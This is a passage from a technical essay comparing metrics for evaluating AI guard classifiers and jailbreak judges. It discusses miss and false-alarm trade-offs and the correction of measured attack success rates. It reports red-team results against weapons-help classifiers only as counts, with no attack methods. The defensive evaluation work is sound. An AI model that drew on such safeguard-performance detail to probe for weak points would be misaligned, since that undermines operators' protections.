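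The guard misses almost a third of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, so its developers still have reason to worry about that set and have made it the main target of their next round of corrections. On Aegis 2.0 the guard's J is almost the same, but it misses only 8% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 27% of harmless ones. An operator mainly worried about harmful responses getting through would much prefer the Aegis behaviour, but couldn't tell from J or MCC which set had it.

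The choice of metric also changes which improvements look large. The developers trained the guard in two phases, the second meant to correct the mistakes of the first. They report that the second phase raised F1 most on XSTest (by 17.4 points) and WildGuardTest (by 13.0). But of the six sets, J rose most on SafeRLHF and BeaverTails (by about 0.21 each) and least on WildGuardTest (by 0.08). On WildGuardTest, the false positive rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, while the miss rate rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%. F1 gives a cut in false positives much more weight there because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones five to one.

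### Informedness or Matthews correlation?

Powers recommends Informedness for grading a system against correct answers. For comparing two raters who are equally likely to be right, he recommends MCC, because it treats them alike.

The first description better fits a guard model and its test labels. The labels are imperfect, but no one would use a guard's output to correct them when ranking the guards.

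*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) makes the main case for MCC over J, and recommends MCC as the default for scientists in every field. Its central argument is that MCC can be high only if four rates are all high: recall, the share of harmless items that are passed, precision, and the share of passed items that are harmless. A high J guarantees the first two and at least one of the others, but a reader cannot tell which one without knowing the prevalence.

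Chicco and colleagues illustrate how Informedness (J) and MCC can disagree with a test for a rare condition. The test catches 100 of 101 positive cases and wrongly flags 5,000 of 99,900 negative ones, giving a J of 0.94 and an MCC of 0.136. It is far better than guessing, as J indicates, but only 2% of the people it flags have the condition. Chicco and colleagues conclude that the two metrics measure different things, and that the test may still be useful because a positive result raises the probability of the condition nineteenfold and a negative result almost rules it out. Similarly, a guard on live traffic could be useful for choosing which messages get a closer look but flag far too many harmless ones to be used for blocking.

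Another of their examples is less convincing. A classifier finds 90,000 of 100,000 positives and 9 of 10 negatives, so J is 0.80 and MCC is 0.027. They call J "clearly misleading" here because almost none of the items labelled negative are negative. But they also point out that this is nearly the previous example with the classes swapped, and there they treated a high J as a correct answer to a different question. A better reason to distrust J here is that one of the two rates it combines, the true negative rate, is estimated from only ten items.

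MCC can also make a classifier look better than it is. In a third example, the classifier labels 90,010 of 90,011 items positive, finding all 90,000 positives but only one of the 11 negatives. This is barely better than always answering "positive". J is 0.09, which reflects that, but MCC is 0.30.

Chicco and colleagues accept three situations in which J is the better choice:

- the prevalence in the test set does not represent the prevalence where the classifier will be used;
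- the classifiers being compared were tested on different data sets;
- the question is how close a classifier is to random guessing.

MCC can rank two classifiers in the wrong order when they are tested on different data sets. For example, classifier A might get 70% of each class right on a balanced set, while classifier B gets 80% of each class right on a set with 5% positives. MCC is 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, so a reader comparing MCCs from two papers would choose A. But B would have the higher MCC if both were tested on the same set, whichever of the two was used.

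These exceptions cover most published comparisons of guard models. Papers average scores over test sets whose share of harmful examples depends on what the builders collected, and they copy scores that older papers reported on different samples. By the reasoning of MCC's defenders, J is the better metric for such comparisons.

The argument for MCC is stronger when an operator tests a guard on a representative sample of their own traffic. Low precision is then a real problem that J would not show. But the operator could look at precision directly, which is easier to interpret than an MCC of 0.26.

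Chicco and colleagues also show that the choice of metric matters on real data. They trained four kinds of classifier to recognize colon cancer from gene activity in 62 people. A decision tree ranked first by MCC, naive Bayes by J and a support vector machine by Markedness. None of these rankings is strong evidence about the classifiers, because each test included only about a dozen people and was repeated ten times. The MCC scores were also close, ranging from 0.408 to 0.447.

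### Objections to kappa

Kappa has fewer defenders as a score for classifiers. Delgado and Tibau say in the title of their 2019 paper that it should be avoided for this purpose, and Opitz lists their study as favouring MCC. Powers cites three older comparisons of kappa with correlation, which found no situation where kappa was preferable. He considers both Cohen's and Fleiss's versions unsuitable for classifiers because they were designed for raters.

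Collot and colleagues similarly object that kappa measures how consistently two annotators label things, whereas a judge should be tested for accuracy against the truth. They add that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. That goes too far, because a judge can match known labels by luck as easily as it can match another annotator, and guessing also scores zero on J, the metric they recommend.

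Their other complaint is that kappa can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the classifier does well on that class. In the prevalence table above, the guard catches 90% of harmful messages and has an accuracy of 0.90 in every row, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.14 as harmful messages become rarer. Researchers who study human raters call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. It follows from the formula, which compares the guard's accuracy with that of a guesser with the same flag rate. When 1% of messages are harmful, the guesser would be right 88% of the time, so the guard is only slightly more accurate.

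A related paradox is that, with the same number of errors, kappa can be higher when the flag rate is further from the prevalence. On the 1,000 example messages, a guard with 65 false alarms and no misses has a kappa of 0.72. The example guard, with 45 false alarms and 20 misses, has a kappa of 0.675, even though its flag rate is closer to the prevalence. This ranking is reasonable for a guard, because 65 false alarms among 900 harmless messages are a smaller failure than 20 misses among 100 harmful ones. It looks strange if the aim is for two raters to use the labels equally often. J ranks the two guards in the same order, with 0.93 and 0.75.

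Changes in traffic are a more practical problem. Powers warns that moving a system to a setting with the opposite class balance can be expected to roughly halve Cohen's kappa but leave Informedness unchanged. He is describing a system that keeps guessing at its old rate, so its flag rate no longer matches the prevalence.

Kappa can even rise when a classifier makes an additional mistake. Suppose a guard reads four messages, misses the only harmful one, wrongly flags two harmless ones and passes the last. Its kappa is −0.50. If it reads a fifth message, also harmless, and wrongly flags that too, its kappa improves to −0.43. In terms of counts,

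$$\kappa = \frac{2\,(TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN)}{(TP+FP)(FP+TN) + (TP+FN)(FN+TN)}$$

An extra false alarm never raises kappa's numerator and always raises its denominator, so it cannot increase a positive kappa. If kappa is negative, the larger denominator can move it closer to zero. The flaw therefore affects only classifiers that are worse than guessing, and it is no reason to distrust the kappa of a working guard.

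Opitz views kappa more favorably than most. He finds it slightly easier to interpret than MCC and less sensitive to uneven flag rates, as the example with equal classes showed. He doesn't name a best metric, arguing that any single number loses information, and suggests that papers with only a few classes report the recall for each. For a guard, these are recall on harmful messages and the share of harmless messages passed. Readers can calculate J from these two numbers, and the other metrics if they also know the prevalence.

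### Can a list of desirable properties settle it?

Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, tried to choose between metrics by listing the properties a good metric should have and proving which metrics have them. The table gives their main results for two classes. They tested balanced accuracy, which has the same properties as J.

| Property | F1 | J | MCC | Kappa |
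|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing has the same expected score at every flag rate | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Swapping "harmful" and "harmless" leaves the score unchanged | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Swapping labels and predictions leaves the score unchanged | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Correcting an error raises the score | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An extra correct decision raises the score and an extra error lowers it | no | yes | yes | no |
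| A classifier that is always wrong gets one fixed minimum score | no | yes | yes | no |
| The score can be turned into a distance | no | no | no | no |

Gösgens and colleagues prove that no metric can have every property in the table, because three of them are incompatible: the fixed score for guessing, the rule that correcting an error raises the score, and the distance property. A distance must obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from one set of labels to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

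The proof needs only a test set of $n$ messages with one harmful message among them. Let a perfect score be 1, and let $t$ be the score for catching the harmful message with one false alarm. Let $s_1$ be the score for missing it with one false alarm, and $s_2$ the score for missing it with two. A guesser who flags one random message is perfect with probability $1/n$ and otherwise gets $s_1$. One who flags two random messages gets $t$ with probability $2/n$ and otherwise $s_2$. If guessing has the same expected score in both cases, then

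$$1 + (n-1)\,s_1 = 2t + (n-2)\,s_2$$

Two sets of labels that each mark one message as harmful, but not the same message, have similarity $s_1$. A third set that marks both messages has similarity $t$ to each of them. The triangle inequality then requires $1 - s_1 \le 2(1-t)$, or $2t - 1 \le s_1$. Substituting for $2t - 1$ from the equation gives $s_1 \le s_2$. A guard that misses the harmful message and raises two false alarms must therefore score at least as well as one that misses it and raises only one, which breaks the rule about correcting errors.

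Gösgens and colleagues suggest giving up the distance property unless an application needs it, and ranking guards does not. MCC satisfies all the remaining properties, and they call it a natural choice for two classes. J fails one of them, because its value changes when labels and predictions swap places. They accept that some applications have reasons to treat the two differently, and grading a guard against a fixed set of labels is surely one of them.

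MCC is also not the only metric that passes these tests. Gösgens and colleagues describe a family of such metrics, which all divide the surplus over guessing, $D$, by some average of $\pi(1-\pi)$ and $b(1-b)$. The geometric mean gives MCC. The harmonic mean gives the ordinary average of Informedness and Markedness, which they rescale and call symmetric balanced accuracy. The arithmetic mean gives a third metric. These three metrics do not agree on the two judges from the start of this section.

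| Average in the denominator | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 0.455 | 0.428 |
| Geometric (MCC) | 0.427 | 0.423 |
| Arithmetic | 0.400 | 0.418 |

All three metrics have every property in the list except distance, yet they disagree about which judge is better, so we can use the list to rule out F1 but not to choose between the judges. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) makes a more general objection to this approach. It classes a fixed score for guessing as a "structural" property, which may be useful and help interpretation but does not reflect what the application requires.

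The disagreements are also common in practice. Gösgens and colleagues took a model Yandex uses to predict rain up to two hours ahead and ran it at six thresholds for twelve days. They checked how often two metrics disagreed about which of two thresholds was better.

| Pair of metrics | Comparisons in which they disagreed |
|---|---|
| F1 and kappa | 3.3% |
| F1 and MCC | 3.4% |
| Kappa and MCC | 6.7% |
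| Balanced accuracy and MCC | 52.0% |
| Balanced accuracy and F1 | 55.6% |
| Balanced accuracy and kappa | 58.9% |

Balanced accuracy gave more weight to catching rain and so favoured lower thresholds. Replacing F1 with kappa or MCC would have changed very few of a forecaster's threshold decisions, but replacing it with J would have reversed more than half of them. These figures come from one model and one kind of weather, and guards may behave differently.

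## Comparing thresholds when misses and false alarms have different costs

Any single score that ranks two thresholds of the same guard must weight misses relative to false alarms. F1, kappa, MCC and J each weight them differently, which explains much of their disagreement, including over the two safety judges.

The exchange rate is easiest to read as a cost ratio, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed harmful message.

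### The exchange rate in each score

Suppose a guard could flag one more message, which is harmful with probability $p$. Let a false alarm cost $C_{FP}$ and a miss cost $C_{FN}$. Flagging the message then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and passing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the guard should flag every message with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Conversely, flagging every message above probability $p$ implies a miss-to-false-alarm cost ratio of $(1-p)/p$. We can therefore work out the cost ratio a score implies by finding the probability above which one more flag raises the score.

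For J the answer is short. On a test set of $N$ messages, one more flag raises recall by $p/(\pi N)$ on average and the false positive rate by $(1-p)/((1-\pi)N)$. J rises if the gain in recall is larger:

$$\frac{p}{\pi} > \frac{1-p}{1-\pi} \iff p > \pi$$

So flagging any message that is more likely than average to be harmful raises J.

Kappa and MCC share the numerator $D$, the surplus over guessing, which one more flag raises by $(p-\pi)/N$ on average. Kappa is $2D/(\pi+b-2\pi b)$, and the flag also changes its denominator by $(1-2\pi)/N$. A fraction rises when the gain in its numerator is larger than the fraction times the gain in its denominator, so kappa rises when

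$$2(p-\pi) > \kappa(1-2\pi) \iff p > \pi + \frac{\kappa(1-2\pi)}{2}$$

For MCC the denominator is $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)\,b(1-b)}$, which grows by a proportion of $(1-2b)/(2b(1-b)N)$. If the guard beats guessing, MCC rises when $D$ grows by a larger proportion. Since $D/(b(1-b))$ is Markedness, this gives

$$p > \pi + \frac{\text{Markedness}\,(1-2b)}{2}$$

The next table applies these rules, and the F/2 rule for F1, to the two safety judges. The thresholds and ratios are calculated from their published counts.

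| Score | Threshold for $p$ at judge A | Threshold for $p$ at judge B | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.083 | 0.083 | 11 |
| MCC | 0.173 | 0.223 | 4.8 (A), 3.5 (B) |
| F1 | 0.226 | 0.236 | 3.4 (A), 3.2 (B) |
| Kappa | 0.241 | 0.256 | 3.1 (A), 2.9 (B) |

Judge A catches 16 more cases than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, so A is the better choice only if one miss is worse than four false alarms. J counts one miss as much as 11 false alarms and ranks A first, while F1 and kappa count it as much as about 3 and rank B first. MCC counts it as much as about 4, so the judges almost tie.

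The two format judges fit the same pattern, with only MCC ranking judge B first. Judge A caught 10 more positive items than judge B but raised 20 more false alarms, so the break-even ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost is 2. On that test set, J implies a ratio of 4, F1 implies 4.4 to 5, and kappa implies about 2.5. MCC implies 1.3 at judge A's operating point and 0.7 at judge B's, where a miss counts for less than a false alarm.

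F1 weights an additional miss $2/F_1 - 1$ times as heavily as an additional false alarm. This ratio is about 1.2 for a guard with an F1 of 0.9 and 3 for a guard with an F1 of 0.5. The ratios in kappa and MCC also change from one classifier to the next. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) uses decision theory to show that no fixed set of costs and benefits reproduces the rankings of F1 or MCC, whereas accuracy and recall each match one.

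Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, objects to F1 for a related reason. The quantity $1-F_1$ is the number of errors divided by the sum of the number of harmful items and the number of flagged items, so if two classifiers make equally many errors, the one that flags more items gets a higher F1. In one of Ferrer's examples, with 500 items in each class, a classifier with 250 false alarms and no misses has an F1 of 0.80, while one with 250 misses and no false alarms has an F1 of 0.67.

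J at least weights misses relative to false alarms by the same ratio for every guard on a given test set, $(1-\pi)/\pi$, but the ratio changes from set to set. With the published counts, it is 6.9 on ToxicChat and 0.5 on Aegis, so a miss on Aegis counts half as much as a false alarm. Ferrer notes that balanced accuracy amounts to assuming that the cost of each error is inversely proportional to the frequency of its class. There is no obvious reason for an operator's priorities to follow that rule.

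### Two guards with the same Informedness

Suppose a strict guard has a recall of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.30, while a lenient guard has a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.01. Both have a J of 0.69. Each classifies a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Guard | Harmful messages missed | False alarms | Precision | J | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 299,700 | 0.3% | 0.69 | 0.048 | 0.007 |
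| Lenient | 300 | 9,990 | 6.5% | 0.69 | 0.212 | 0.120 |

The strict guard blocks almost a third of all traffic. Compared with the lenient guard, it catches 290 more harmful messages and raises 289,710 more false alarms, or 999 for each extra catch. The two guards still have the same J because there are 999 harmless messages for every harmful one.

On a balanced test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, the strict guard catches 145 more harmful messages than the lenient one and raises 145 more false alarms. The two guards tie on kappa and MCC, but the strict guard has the higher F1, 0.865 to 0.819. A developer who chose by F1 on this set would deploy the strict guard, even though the lenient one has a much higher F1 on the traffic.

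Collot and colleagues advise setting the threshold where J is highest, but their advice is for judges, whose flags don't block anyone. A guard that used this threshold on the traffic above would block every message with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

### Publishing both error rates

The simplest remedy is to report both recall and the false positive rate. A guard with higher recall and a lower false positive rate than another is better at every prevalence and cost ratio, provided the rates hold on the operator's traffic.

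Collot and colleagues considered this and rejected it for judges, because two numbers can point in opposite directions and leave the reader without a winner. That does happen, but a single score only settles the matter by applying an exchange rate the reader never sees. With both rates, readers can calculate the cost ratio at which two operating points break even. For a point 1 with more flags and a point 2 with fewer, it is

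$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\text{FPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_2}{\text{TPR}_1 - \text{TPR}_2}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence in the reader's own traffic. Above this ratio, the point with more flags is better. For the two safety judges, the break-even ratio is 4 at the test set's prevalence of 8.3%, but it would be 36 if only 1% of responses were violations.

The same formula can be used to compare two thresholds of one guard. For VoiceSHIELD-Small, the guard for spoken input, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.10 raised recall by 4 percentage points and the false positive rate by 0.45 points. J is higher at the lower threshold (0.980 against 0.944). But if 1% of recordings are malicious, the lower threshold is better only when a miss is worse than 11 false alarms. If 0.1% are malicious, it is better only when a miss is worse than 112 false alarms.

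*TWGuard* tests three versions of its guard for Taiwanese text, and F1 and J rank them in opposite orders. Chu and colleagues trained one version on data with a natural share of harmful prompts (7%) and two on balanced data, one of them with extra prompts written by a language model. The counts and J below are calculated from their published rates on 133 harmful and 532 harmless prompts.

| Training data | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | F1 | J |
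|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 125 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.938 |
| Balanced, with extra prompts | 128 | 5 | 0.962 | 0.953 |
| Balanced, without extra prompts | 130 | 9 | 0.956 | 0.961 |

The version in the last row catches five more harmful prompts than the one in the first row but raises eight more false alarms, so the two are equally good if a miss is 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. F1 implies a ratio of about 1.1 here, and J implies a ratio of 4. At a prevalence of 7%, the break-even ratio would be about 5. Chu and colleagues chose the natural mix and called control of false positives the most practically meaningful difference between the versions. The counts show that the versions differ on only a handful of prompts, so another sample could change their order on either metric.

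A pair of rates describes a guard at only one threshold, so it cannot show whether a guard with low recall is a poor classifier or a good one with a high threshold. The false positive rate also depends on which harmless messages the test contains. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in 13 language settings, built from national AI rules, and a guard called BabelGuard. The larger version of BabelGuard flagged 6% of the harmless prompts in the basic set, but 19% in a harder set whose harmless prompts mention forbidden topics for legitimate reasons. Neither figure estimates the rate on ordinary traffic, where few messages are so borderline.

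### Showing the whole curve

The ROC curve gets around the problem of the single threshold. If one guard's curve is above another's everywhere, it is the better guard for any operator. An operator can also read the best threshold off the curve. As the threshold falls, the guard gains recall and false alarms, and lowering it further is worthwhile as long as the curve is steeper than

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{FP}}{\pi\,C_{FN}}$$

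At a prevalence of 1% and a cost ratio of 10, this slope is 9.9, so each extra percentage point of false positive rate must add at least 9.9 points of recall. Maximizing J instead lowers the threshold until the ROC curve's slope falls to 1, regardless of prevalence or costs.

Curves often cross, so comparing ten guards is easier with a single number for each. The usual choice is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random harmful message gets a higher score than a random harmless one. But most of that area covers thresholds nobody would use. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a false positive rate of 1% already means about ten false alarms for every harmful message in the traffic, and the other 99% of the horizontal axis covers even higher false positive rates.

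The statistician David Hand, one of Christen's co-authors, has a deeper objection to the area under the ROC curve. If operators pick the best threshold for their costs, the area is an average over cost ratios, with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores, so two classifiers are compared under different assumptions about costs. Hand would rather base the weights on what is known about the problem. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) discusses this view and shows that the expected loss over a range of costs also depends on how the operator sets the threshold.

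The precision-recall curve shows more of what an operator sees, because precision falls as false alarms increase relative to correct detections. Chu and colleagues report that the area under this curve rose from 0.654 for their starting model to 0.970 for TWGuard. They chose this metric because it does not depend on a threshold, but it does vary with prevalence, and they set the share of harmful prompts in their test at 20%, almost three times the share in their full collection.

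### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Another approach is to set every guard to the same false positive rate and compare how much harmful content each one catches. Because all the guards then raise equally many false alarms, nobody has to decide how many false alarms a miss is worth. This approach suits operators who set a limit on false alarms, such as one wrongly refused request in a thousand.

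In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic test classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They mostly set the threshold so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats with language models, then measure how many attacks get through in about 7,000 exchanges where people tried to extract such help. At this setting, their best linear probe, a classifier that reads the language model's internal activity and needs very little compute, let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It performed nearly as well as a separate language model trained for the job.

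The fixed rate holds only for the messages used to set it. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and on Anthropic's own traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The overall rate can also hide which users get the false alarms. At the same rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers.

Small test sets can't measure false positive rates as low as 0.1%. WildGuardTest has 946 harmless prompts, so that rate corresponds to about one false alarm. A developer would need 100,000 harmless messages to base the threshold on 100 false alarms. Even with enough data, the choice of rate matters, because the guard with the best recall at 0.1% may not have the best recall at 1%.

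### Guards without an adjustable score

Curves and fixed rates both require a score for each message, but many guards return only a label. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guards on a test built from more than 150 safety policies. They decided against the area under the precision-recall curve because several commercial services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, do not reveal a score. For guards that are language models, the probability of the word "unsafe" can serve as a score, but Kang, Chen and colleagues saw no clear evidence that it reliably estimates the probability of harm.

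Comparing thresholds on a curve only requires a score that ranks messages from most to least suspicious. A score with very few levels is a more serious problem. In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), language models debate whether a response breaks a written policy, and another model then gives the response a total threat rating from 2 to 6. A whole-number scale with five levels allows only four useful thresholds, so nobody could set this system to a false positive rate of exactly 0.1%.

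If a guard has a single operating point, its ROC curve consists of two straight lines, one from the lower left corner to that point and one from there to the upper right corner. The area under the curve is $(1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})/2$, which equals balanced accuracy, so reporting it adds no information beyond J.

A fair comparison is still possible if only one guard has a fixed threshold. The tester can adjust the other guard to match the fixed guard's false positive rate, then compare recall. The result applies only at that operating point, but anyone using the fixed guard has to operate there.

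### Expected cost on real traffic

Expected cost makes the exchange rate explicit. In Ferrer's version, with correct decisions costing nothing, the average cost per message is

$$\text{EC} = C_{FN}\,\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}) + C_{FP}\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

The two rates come from the test set, but a developer can set $\pi$ to the prevalence expected in deployment without adding or removing test messages. Scores from different test sets then at least use the same costs and prevalence.

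To make the result easier to interpret, Ferrer divides it by the cost of passing everything or the cost of flagging everything, whichever is lower. A ratio above 1 means that the operator would do better with that trivial rule than with the classifier. The next table shows this ratio for the strict and lenient guards at a prevalence of 0.1%.

| Cost ratio | Strict guard | Lenient guard | Cheaper trivial rule |
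|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.0 | 1.30 | pass everything |
| 100 | 3.01 | 0.40 | pass everything |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.31 | flag everything |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 3.01 | flag everything |

Both guards have a J of 0.69, but an operator should use neither at a cost ratio of 10, only the lenient one at 100, and only the strict one at 10,000. They tie near 1,000, where the normalized cost is 0.31, or 1 minus J. This follows from Ferrer's formulas, which imply that J always equals 1 minus the normalized cost at the ratio $(1-\pi)/\pi$, and that MCC is J multiplied by a factor that depends on the flag rate.

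Normalized cost can also show that a guard with a seemingly good F1 is no better than having no guard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and a guard misses 10 of them and raises 90 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.64, far above the 0.18 for flagging everything. But it makes 100 errors, the same number as having no guard, so its normalized cost is 1 when both kinds of error cost the same.

Some medical researchers use a similar measure called net benefit. They divide the number of false alarms by the cost ratio and subtract the result from the number of cases caught. At a ratio of 100, the lenient guard catches 700 cases per million messages and has a net benefit of 600. The strict guard catches 990 but has a net benefit of about −2,000. Ferrer prefers normalized cost because net benefit has no fixed value that marks a useless classifier.

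An operator can also apply the cost rule directly to each message, but only if the guard's probabilities match the traffic. Suppose a guard's probabilities were fitted to a data set in which half the messages are harmful, and it gives a message a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic with one harmful message in 1,000, the odds are 999 times lower, so the chance is only 0.9%. With a cost ratio of 100, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%, so the guard should let the message pass. This calculation assumes that the harmful and harmless messages in the traffic each resemble their counterparts in the data set.

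The main weakness of expected cost is that somebody has to supply the costs and the prevalence. Ferrer recommends setting costs with experts in the application, and reports that speech researchers have long done this when testing systems that recognize speakers by voice. Setting costs is harder for guard developers because a missed insult and a missed recipe for a nerve agent are both false negatives, and one average cost fits neither. Prevalence is also hard to estimate when most harmful traffic is unlabelled, and it can jump when attackers find a new method.

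Publishing the miss rate, the false alarm rate and a table of total costs at several ratios of miss cost to false alarm cost would let readers pick the row closest to their own situation. The table would not help if the error rates change. A guard that attackers are trying to fool will probably have lower recall than it had on a fixed test set.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that its first classifier can have more false positives because its flags send an exchange to a stronger classifier instead of directly causing a refusal. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Anthropic's traffic in December 2025, the first stage flagged about 5.5% of the traffic and the complete system refused 0.05%. The first stage would perform very poorly if it were judged alone as a filter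 that blocks messages.

### What developers publish

Several test builders now report the false positive rate alongside F1. Kang and colleagues use it to measure over-refusal, and found that guards tend to err towards missing harm. Chu and colleagues report it because, in their experience of running guards, false positives annoy users and raise maintenance costs. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports both error rates, with false positive rates averaging 4.3% for its smaller model and 3.5% for its larger one.

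The extra column can change a ranking. The next table shows the five guards with the highest F1 on the responses in *BABELSAFE*, out of the 13 that Zhao and colleagues tested. J is calculated from their figures.

| Guard | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
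| BabelGuard-1.5B | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Llama-Guard-3-1B comes third on F1, although it did no better than chance on this test, flagging 45% of both harmful and harmless responses. The published rates suggest that about 45% of the responses were harmful, so a guard that flagged every response would have an F1 of about 0.62, roughly level with second place.

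On the basic prompts in the same test, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and the smaller BabelGuard both have an F1 of 0.85. GPT-OSS-Safeguard catches 94% of harmful prompts and flags 27% of harmless ones, while BabelGuard catches 83% and flags 13%. If 1% of an operator's prompts were harmful and these rates held, GPT-OSS-Safeguard would be the better choice only if a miss were worse than about 126 false alarms.

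*The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports a similar near-tie for a small guard built to run on a specialized chip. The guard scores within one F1 point of the strongest open guard but flags fewer than half as many harmless prompts. Judged by F1 alone, it would look slightly worse.

Suleymanov and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for most of their test sets, but they give specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) only for one set that people labelled by hand.

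Companies that run guards on live products can publish the share of real traffic that the guard refuses, which test builders cannot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 from its chatbot. Anthropic's own summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, says the increase was not statistically significant.

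Cunningham and colleagues report refusal rates for four later systems and the number of high-risk weaknesses that hired attackers found. A weakness counts as high-risk if one attack gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Refused on real traffic | High-risk weaknesses found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
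| Two stages | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But its own version of the previous-generation system had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement predates the new design. The weaknesses are also too few to rank the final three systems by security.

A refusal rate counts correct refusals as well as false positives. When harm is rare, it is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate. If a guard refuses 0.05% of traffic, its false positive rate would be barely more than 0.05% even if every refusal were a mistake. Recall on real traffic is unknown, so readers cannot calculate J, MCC or expected cost for any of these systems.

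Anthropic's more recent figures are less precise. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. According to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a flagged request is either blocked or passed to the older Opus 4.8, depending on the user's preference. Anthropic said that more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8, so up to 5% may have had one. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% above because a session can contain many requests.

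Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives but accepting them because misuse could be catastrophic. Under the cost rule, if one miss were as bad as a million false alarms, it would be right to block any query with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Such a filter would have a low F1 score even if it did exactly what its operator wanted.

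Anthropic soon loosened that setting. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's system card for the later Fable 5.1 describes a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but safeguards that trigger more often than Opus 5's.

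## Using an imperfect judge to measure jailbreak success

A jailbreak judge's errors distort the measured attack success rate rather than block anyone's request. Collot and colleagues start from this problem and conclude that J is the right score for a judge.

### How a judge shrinks the difference between models

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $x$ of its responses. The judge flags a share TPR of those and a share FPR of the others, so the measured rate is

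$$y = \text{TPR}\,x + \text{FPR}\,(1-x) = \text{FPR} + J x$$

If the true rates of two models differ by $\Delta x$, the FPR terms cancel and the measured rates differ by $J\,\Delta x$. A judge with a J of 0.5 therefore halves every difference.

If one model misbehaves in 5% of its responses and another in 10%, then at the error rates of the two safety judges compared earlier, judge A (J = 0.614) would flag 17.6% and 20.6% of their responses, and judge B (J = 0.491) would flag 10.0% and 12.4%. Both judges rank the models correctly, but the 5-point gap shrinks to 3.1 points with A and 2.5 with B. The second model misbehaves twice as often as the first, yet its measured rate is only 17% higher with A and 25% higher with B. B comes closer to the true ratio because it raises fewer false alarms.

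All four measured rates are too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The errors cancel when there are as many false alarms as misses, which happens at a true rate of about 38% for judge A and 15% for judge B.

### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the equation for $x$ gives a correction:

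$$x = \frac{y - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

Lee and colleagues credit this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who wanted to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction turns judge A's 20.6% back into 10%.

The corrected rate is much less certain than the measured one. If the judge reads $n$ responses, and its error rates come from $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless labelled examples, the variance is approximately

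$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{y(1-y)}{n} + (1-x)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + x^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

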